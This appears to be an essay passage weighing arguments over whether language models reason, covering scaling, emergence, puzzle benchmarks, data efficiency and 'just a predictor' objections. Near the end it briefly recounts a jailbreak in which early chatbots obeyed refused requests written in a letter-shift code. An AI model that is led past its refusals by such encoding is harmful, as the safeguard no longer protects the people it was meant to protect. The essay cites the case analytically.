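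The formula didn't predict those test results. Chinchilla and Gopher hardly differ in loss: Chinchilla's corresponds to a typical probability of 14.7% for the right token, and Gopher's to 14.0%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. An average over all tokens can hide a large improvement on a few of them. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 90%. It has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045, about a tenth of the small gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

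The formula also applies only to text like the model's training data. A model's loss on web pages could fall without any improvement on problems unlike anything on the web, so the scaling law can't be used to answer the critic. Even for ordinary language tasks, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

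For a while, researchers thought that scaling produced new abilities unpredictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as three-digit addition, on which small models did hardly better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule usually created the jump. For example, a rule might give a model credit for a ten-digit answer only if all ten digits are right.

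| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

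They were right about the curves, though a wrong sum with seven correct digits is of little use to someone who needs the correct one. Neither view settles whether scaling merely widens what a model has seen, because an ability can grow gradually and still be general. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied, for example, learned its general method of addition gradually.

### The Bitter Lesson and the word "merely"

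The best-known defence of scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that building human knowledge into a program gives better results in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler method that can use more of it performs better. Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, identifies search and learning as the methods that benefit most.

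Chess is one of Sutton's examples. He recalls that when Deep Blue won in 1997, researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game were bad losers and dismissed its method as brute force. Deep Blue supports his lesson less well than he suggests, because its designers had also built in a good deal of chess knowledge. AlphaZero is a better example because it learned by playing against itself.

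A critic can accept Sutton's lesson in full and still object that it concerns engineering, not intelligence. A fishing company might learn over 70 years that bigger nets always catch more than cleverly designed ones, and nobody would conclude that the bigger nets are clever. The objection is fair against anyone who cites Sutton as proof that scaled-up systems are intelligent. But it doesn't show that they aren't intelligent, because we can't tell what a method does with computation from how much it uses.

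"Merely" implies that the system's abilities come entirely from its size and not from its method. A language model from 2007 shows the limits of size alone. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, by Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, describes training it on up to 2 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla was trained on. The model counted how often sequences of up to five words occurred and stored as many as 300 billion of them. It was good at judging which of two translations sounded more natural. But it predicted each word from at most the four before it, so it could never have worked through a word problem, and another trillion tokens would only have given it more sequences to store.

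That model was merely scaled up. Chinchilla does far more with less text, so the difference must lie in the method. To make the same objection to a neural network, a critic has to show that training only stores more examples. Researchers have found that networks can contain procedures for adding numbers, which is evidence against this.

Sometimes the critic is also wrong about the scaling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

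Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that, with the techniques behind reasoning models, they could cut pre-training spending tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million to pre-train and still $2 million to post-train.

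So GPT-5 wasn't just GPT-4.5 with a bigger budget. But Epoch counts only the final training run, and it thinks OpenAI's total spending on development, including experiments, probably went up. Post-training was also growing very fast, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more computation again. The episode refutes the claim that models improve only by getting bigger, but developers were still scaling up post-training.

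### The Illusion of Thinking

If scaling only widens the range of what a model has seen, the model should fail when a familiar puzzle grows beyond its usual size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested this with four puzzles, two of which caused most of the later argument.

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.
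- In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost nothing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

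The oddest result supports the critics best. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that all but the smallest River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. If so, Claude's success depended on how familiar the puzzle was, not on how long its solution was.

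*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out a plain mistake in the Apple team's tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They have since dropped those puzzles, and they correctly add that most of the models had already failed at three pairs.

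Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit in Apple's test. But 8 disks take only about 2,600. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and proposed that models cut their answers short on purpose. One model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. That can't be the usual reason for failure, though, because with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answer hit the limit in its tests with up to 8 disks. When Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still began to have trouble at around 8 disks.

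Lawsen got a better result by asking for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. The program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it. Even if they did, it contains a rule that works for any number of disks, which a model that had stored only solved puzzles wouldn't have.

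### Small slips in long tasks

A model can learn the rule and still fail to carry it out. If it makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, it completes the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Its accuracy collapses between five and eight disks, although the way it works hasn't changed. This is the same arithmetic that made abilities seem to appear suddenly, because the simulator also counts an attempt as correct only when every move is right.

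Real errors are less regular. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate fits the data badly. They assume instead that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens it needs, until they tip it into a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is:

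accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If r is 0.0001, the accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli used about 200,000 prompts to test the general formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task, which they then had to modify. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

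Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Extra knowledge can't explain this, since every model was given all the information it needed. Scaling made the models more reliable at carrying out a procedure.

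A small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. In practice, Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Making a model larger didn't fix this, but having it reason before answering did. GPT-5 carried out over 2,100 steps in one go, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432.

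Results on River Crossing also changed with newer models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. Examples of that size must be very rare on the web. A four-person boat makes the puzzle easy because a simple pattern can be repeated, and Gemini evidently found one. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

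Models still fail when puzzles get long enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and report abrupt falls in accuracy. (The paper should be read with some caution, because it lists parameter counts for models whose developers have never published any.) They argue that a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But they also give the chance of success as p^L, where p is the accuracy of each step and L is the number of steps, and note that this leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall therefore doesn't show whether a model is matching patterns or reasoning soundly with occasional slips.

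### How much data a child needs

By early adolescence, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Some developers have trained models on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Practice counts against intelligence on Chollet's definition, so anyone who accepts that definition can object to this much training no matter how well the model performs.

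Part of the difference in training data between a model and a child comes from the model learning things no child knows, such as law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. Another part comes from training methods that weren't designed to save data. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, teams trained models on at most 100 million words, and its organisers reported that the best entries did better on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. However, those small models had gone over the same text many times, and they couldn't do most of what a chatbot does.

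Defenders of AI also reply that a newborn brain isn't a blank network. Evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair comparison would be between a model's pre-training and evolution and childhood combined. This is partly right, but the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each carrying 2 bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one and have to encode general rules for wiring the brain. Evolution also can't have taught anyone algebra or Python, because both are far too recent. People instead inherit a brain that can learn such things from little data. The reply therefore explains why children need so little data, but defenders who make it also have to concede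 that children do.

In *Direct Fit to Nature*, Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein (2020) question whether brains learn in a fundamentally different way from large artificial networks. Scientists usually look for a simple rule with few adjustable numbers, because such a rule extends beyond the data. Newton's law of gravity, for example, works for planets that nobody had seen when he wrote it. Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and large artificial networks have so many adjustable connections that they can fit a dense and varied stream of experience directly, without finding the rule behind it. Such a system interpolates, meaning it handles a new case based on how close it is to cases it has met. If its experience covers nearly everything it will need, it seldom has to go beyond that experience.

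Face recognition fits this account. People recognise thousands of faces without knowing any rule for it, and they do worse with faces from ethnic groups they have rarely seen. If much of human perception works by direct fit, then direct fit can't by itself disqualify a machine from being intelligent, at least for anyone who counts perception as part of intelligence.

The argument is weaker for mathematics or for learning the rules of an unfamiliar game. Hasson and colleagues treat deliberate reasoning as resting on direct fit, but they don't show how direct fit leads to it. They also accept that a directly fitted system fails outside the range of its experience, which was the critic's original objection to scaled-up models.

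### Two predictions that differ

The two sides expect different results if someone trains models of several sizes by the same method and tests them all on unfamiliar tasks.

| What to measure | If scaling only widens what the model has seen | If scaling also improves general methods |
|---|---|---|
| Performance far from the training data | Larger models gain on familiar tasks, and the gains fade to nothing as the tasks become stranger | Larger models gain on strange tasks too |
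| Data needed for each new skill | A large model needs about as many examples as a small one | A large model needs fewer |

For the first measurement, a tester could use addition in base 10, then base 9, then a number system invented for the test. It is hard to know how far a task lies from the training data, because most developers keep that data secret. The tester can use models with public training data or create the tasks after the model is trained.

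GPT-6 Astra's results on the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 and the letter games of DiG-bench are good evidence that a current model can handle unfamiliar rules, and on ARC-AGI-3 it used fewer moves than people did. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because OpenAI changed more than size from one model to the next.

The clearest evidence on size alone comes from 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and showed each one a few worked examples of a task in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that the larger models made better use of the examples. That supports the right-hand column, but many of the tasks were ordinary, such as translation and arithmetic, so the examples may only have shown the model which of its existing skills to use.

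Testing a model on a rare language avoids most of that difficulty. Kalamang, spoken in western Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences into the prompt of its model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, that nearly all the benefit in such experiments comes from the translated examples rather than the explanations of grammar. Even so, a model that learns from a few thousand examples is learning from very little data. To find out whether scaling is responsible, someone would have to repeat the experiment with an invented language and models of several sizes, and count how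 many sentences each model needs.

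## Arguments that an AI is "just" something simple, and the comparison with humans

Some objections to language models don't depend on any test result. Some critics say a model is just a next-token predictor, or just statistics. Others call it a stochastic parrot, a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a system that strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. If such an objection is sound, nobody needs to check for leaked questions or faulty scoring, because nothing the model writes could show that it reasons.

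### The missing premise

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that predicts the next token can reason.
3. So a language model doesn't reason.

Critics usually leave out premise 2 and use the word "just" in its place. Without that word, most engineers would accept the description "it's a next-token predictor", which doesn't rule out other things being true of the system. The forum post *against llm reductionism* recommends avoiding "just" altogether, because it leads readers to believe more specific claims that nobody has argued for, such as that models rely purely on rote memorisation.

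Premise 2 wrongly assumes that a thing with a true and simple description can't also have a richer property. A calculator is a set of switches turning on and off, and it also adds. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the Redescription Fallacy. They give the example of someone who says a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it the "Just an X" fallacy.

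The piano also shows what a good argument of this kind would look like. A hammer strikes the string once and falls back, so a pianist can't make a note grow louder after playing it, though a violinist can. Here the simple description explains why something is impossible. A similar explanation applies to Google's 2007 translation model, which could look back only four words. Critics of today's models would also need to explain how a model's simple description rules out an ability.

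Aaronson jokingly describes the habit of dismissing an AI as "just a" something simple as a religion called "Justaism". A reader once told him that GPT doesn't interpret sentences but only seems to. He replied that in that case it won't change civilisation, but will only seem to. This is a good answer to people who conclude that AI will have little effect because it doesn't really think. It doesn't show that GPT interprets anything, which Aaronson treats as a separate question.

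### What predicting the next token can require

"Next-token predictor" can describe how developers trained a model, how it writes, or how it works inside. The term is incomplete as a description of training, since most models now also go through reinforcement learning. It is accurate about how a model writes, but that doesn't distinguish the model from a person, who also types one character at a time. The critic's objection depends on the third meaning, that the model internally does nothing more than register which words tend to follow which, and this doesn't follow from the other two.

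In January 2026, Aaronson, in *I Had A Dream*, described a dream in which another computer science professor told him that a neural network is a giant lookup table, sliced up and recombined to disguise what is going on, and that it understands no more than a lookup table does. One reader agreed that such a network could never be smarter than the internet it came from. Another, Nadbor, answered with an example. Suppose a training text says, "I multiplied two primes and got 8,633. The primes were". The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but to predict the next words reliably, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time. So predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. The example doesn't show how much of that ability a given model acquires.

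Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, apply the same reduction to people. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, so by the critic's reasoning we would be "just next-child producers". The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They admit that evolution may have favoured thinking more strongly than text prediction does, because our ancestors lived in a richer environment and had to compete for resources. The comparison therefore refutes premise 2 but leaves open whether training has produced reasoning in any particular model.

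*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) develops the comparison with humans and argues that critics confuse the levels set out below.

| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | A company that wanted a product |
| How it learns | Largely by predicting what the senses will report next | Largely by predicting the next token |
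| What it has learned | Facts about tigers, a method for doing sums | Facts about tigers, a method for doing sums |
| What carries this out | Neurons | Multiplications of large tables of numbers |

Alexander argues that critics are wrong to describe a pupil by what she has learned but a model by how it learns. A pupil adding two numbers is carrying the one, not thinking about having children or about which word her teacher will say next.

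He supports this with Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities, such as the number of characters already on the line, as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. A table of which words usually come before a line break would not contain these representations or make these comparisons.

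The second row of the table is the least secure because it relies on predictive coding, an influential theory of the brain that neuroscientists still debate. But Alexander's main point doesn't depend on that theory, since the row about evolution already shows that a system's methods needn't resemble the goal that shaped it. He also accepts that people and models may use different algorithms and that some of the differences may matter. Researchers would have to study the methods to find those differences, and calling a system "just" something simple discourages them from doing so.

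### Words without a world

Some critics do say what they think AI systems lack. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language, and the training text contains only words. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt this argument from their complaint.

Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages the small talk. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and has no idea what to suggest.

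A chatbot today would give sensible advice about the bear. This is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute the argument, because a chatbot's training text is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from. A more serious difficulty is that many models now learn from images and from the results of running programs, as well as from text. Bender and Koller had accepted that a system might learn some meaning from such data. Their argument is still a reason to ask what a model's words are connected to, but the answer now depends on the model.

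### Explaining the fluency away

Other critics offer a reason why a model would sound intelligent whether or not it was. Suppose a parrot says "I'm hungry", and you then learn that its owner says this every morning. The words are no longer evidence that the parrot wants food. It might still be hungry, but it would have said the same thing after a large meal. Philosophers call this kind of argument debunking.

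*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines debunking arguments about language models. Two of the four researchers work at Google. The paper sets two conditions for an argument to show that a mental ability is superfluous. The debunking explanation must compete with the explanation that cites the ability, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better of the two.

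The objection "It's just multiplying matrices" usually fails the first condition. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying that she expected rain, and most people accept both explanations. A critic who thinks a mechanical explanation of a machine's behavior rules out a psychological one has to say why the same isn't true for a person.

The explanation from training often fails the second condition because it fits every possible output. A model answering a sum is predicting the next token whether its answer is right or wrong. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) mentions GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "Next-token predictor" describes all of these models, so it can't explain the difference in their scores. By contrast,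 the hypothesis that a model has a certain ability predicts success on other tasks that require that ability.

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the objection has force in one important case. Human writing contains many descriptions of pain and joy, so a model trained on it would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. The probability that the model writes "that hurts" is about the same if it feels pain as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the words are hardly evidence of pain.

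The same reasoning is much weaker against a correct solution to a new problem. A system trained on human text that could only recombine familiar phrases would rarely produce a valid proof of something nobody had proved. To debunk such a proof, a critic must also claim that the model recalled it or found a shortcut, and testers can check that claim with new problems. Debunking is therefore more effective against what models say about themselves than against answers that can be checked.

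In 2021, Bender and colleagues made the stronger claim that a language model's text reflects no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of what its reader is thinking, because the system never learned by exchanging thoughts with anyone. If they are right, understanding can't be what explains the text. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what readers think by learning to predict what people write, or by being trained on people's preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young to say which learning histories understanding requires. This is a fair answer to a confident denial, but not knowing what understanding requires is no reason to think that a model does understand.

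### The exchange of February 2026

That month, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that current AI already has general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, as required by the Turing test. The second is expert achievement, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two.

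*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, summarizes an argument for applying the same standard to machines as to people. On this argument, we infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test settles the matter.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to the commentary with the lookup table, which Block had argued could converse without any intelligence. This is a sound objection to the informal definition the commentary starts from, that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But it is a weak objection to the evidence, because no table that fits in the universe could get through a minute or two of unpredictable talk. Maudlin thinks the table's size doesn't matter. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without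 being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he was supposed to show.

Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance wouldn't be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, good answers from a person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know that a human brain produced them, and we don't know this about a machine's answers. Maudlin is right that using this information isn't prejudice. But while the shopper's suspicion gives her a reason to cut the apple open, she can't conclude that it's wax until she does.

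Others thought that Chen and colleagues had changed their standard. Daniel Story noted that they first defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then called it human-centred bias to require control of a body, which humans can also do. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer, and criticises the commentary for switching from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though they were the same.

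The discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* included several claims that models lack specific abilities. These claims are more useful than "it's just statistics" because people can investigate them.

- The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argued that models decide cases like law students, not like judges. Judges sometimes act on political or economic considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that reads the opinions can't learn them. One reader replied that this is ignorance and not a lack of intelligence. Leiter's own comparison supports the reply, because few people would deny that law students are intelligent.
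- Another reader passed on a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. The drawings were good, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. Someone who works in computer vision blamed the way developers had attached the image software to the language model, and expected models to pass within one to three years.
- A third reader saw no evidence that models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. By September, GPT-6 Astra had settled several of Erdős's open conjectures.

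Will Conner, on Daily Nous, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues had already answered this objection by comparing language models to the oracle of Delphi, who would count as intelligent even though she spoke only when someone asked her a question. The example shows that a system can be intelligent without acting on its own initiative, but not that it could cope with a new situation without working out what was worth doing. The games in ARC-AGI-3 only partly test the ability to work this out, because their designers set the goal in advance.

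### The parity test

To apply equal standards, we can test any objection by asking whether it would also disqualify a person who had done the same thing.

| What the critic says about the machine | A person who does the same | What we usually say about the person |
|---|---|---|
| It practised on similar questions | A student works through twenty years of past papers | She has prepared well |
| It recalled part of the answer | A chess player knows the first fifteen moves of an opening by heart | She knows her openings, and her later moves will show how well she plays |
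| It made many attempts | A mathematician fills a notebook with failed proofs before one works | She proved the theorem |
| It had seen the test | A student buys a stolen copy of the exam | Her mark doesn't count |

The objection about the stolen exam passes the parity test because we apply it to people too. The others fail if the critic means that practice, recall or repeated attempts can never be part of intelligence. They may still succeed as objections to the evidence, provided the critic would say the same of a person in the same position. For example, we would be less impressed by how quickly the student learns if she had worked through a million past papers instead of twenty years' worth.

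Chen and colleagues overlook this when they answer the complaint that models need far more data than children. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but the complaint is about learning, and most people would expect the one who needed a year to learn shogi faster if both took it up.

Parity also fails because most exams are designed for people. When psychologists validate a test, they check that people who score well on it also do well at whatever it is meant to predict. That result may not carry over to anything other than people. Among older people, for example, a strong grip predicts a longer life, but a bench vice's even stronger grip is not a sign of health.

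An exam also leaves out skills that every candidate is assumed to have. Medical licensing exams don't check whether a candidate can tell a patient from a visitor, because anyone who couldn't would not have finished medical school. A machine could pass the written exam and still be unable to do this. The same score therefore supports fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person until someone has tested the machine on those skills.

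Joshua Zelinsky gave a real example in reply to Aaronson's post. Some early chatbots complied with requests they would normally have refused when users wrote the requests in a simple code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. You couldn't safely assume that those chatbots would refuse a request in code because they refused it in ordinary text, as you could with a person who refused because she found the request repugnant.

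Failures can mislead in the same way. An adult who miscounted the r's in "strawberry" would probably have trouble with spelling or counting. But a language model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception.

Some AI failures have close human parallels. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when testers changed the story so that the mother had died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answer two, although Noah built the Ark. Nobody concludes from this mistake that people can't reason, so failing the altered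 riddle is not enough on its own to show that models can't reason.

### Reading a mind into fluent text

People can also make the opposite mistake of inferring a whole human mind from humanlike sentences. Researchers often call this the Eliza effect, after Weizenbaum's program. Hussain and colleagues accept this danger but warn that people also tend to regard human thought as too special to exist anywhere else. They cite research showing that people often prefer a human adviser to an algorithm that performs as well or better.

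Cappelen and Dever go furthest in crediting models with minds. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", one that can know, believe, desire and wonder. Rejecting the "Just an X" fallacy removes a bad reason for denying that a model has mental states such as desires, but showing that it has them takes a separate argument.

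Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more cautious view, which they call modest inflationism. They argue that some mental states require more of a system than others. On one undemanding account, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on what the system does. They think we can say that a model with such states believes things in this sense, even if human belief involves more. Consciousness requires more, and they doubt that current systems have it. They also treat people's readiness to describe chatbots in mental terms as some evidence about what words like "belief" cover. That evidence is weak, since people were just as ready to describe ELIZA that way.

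Researchers who study animals have had to deal with both mistakes. They have long followed Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a higher ability if a lower one would explain what it did. Millière and Buckner suggest a version for language models, in which researchers begin with the hypothesis that the model is "just a lookup table" and then try to refute it by experiment. They think the evidence already refutes it.

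The rule is most useful when a model writes about itself. One commenter on Daily Nous imagined a chatbot that writes "I'm being enslaved! Free me!" and pointed out that producing this familiar kind of sentence doesn't show that its goals have changed. The same applies to apologies. When a colleague apologises for a mistake, we assume that she regrets it and will be more careful. A chatbot can apologise just as well and repeat the mistake in its next reply, so we have to give it the same task again to find out whether anything has changed.
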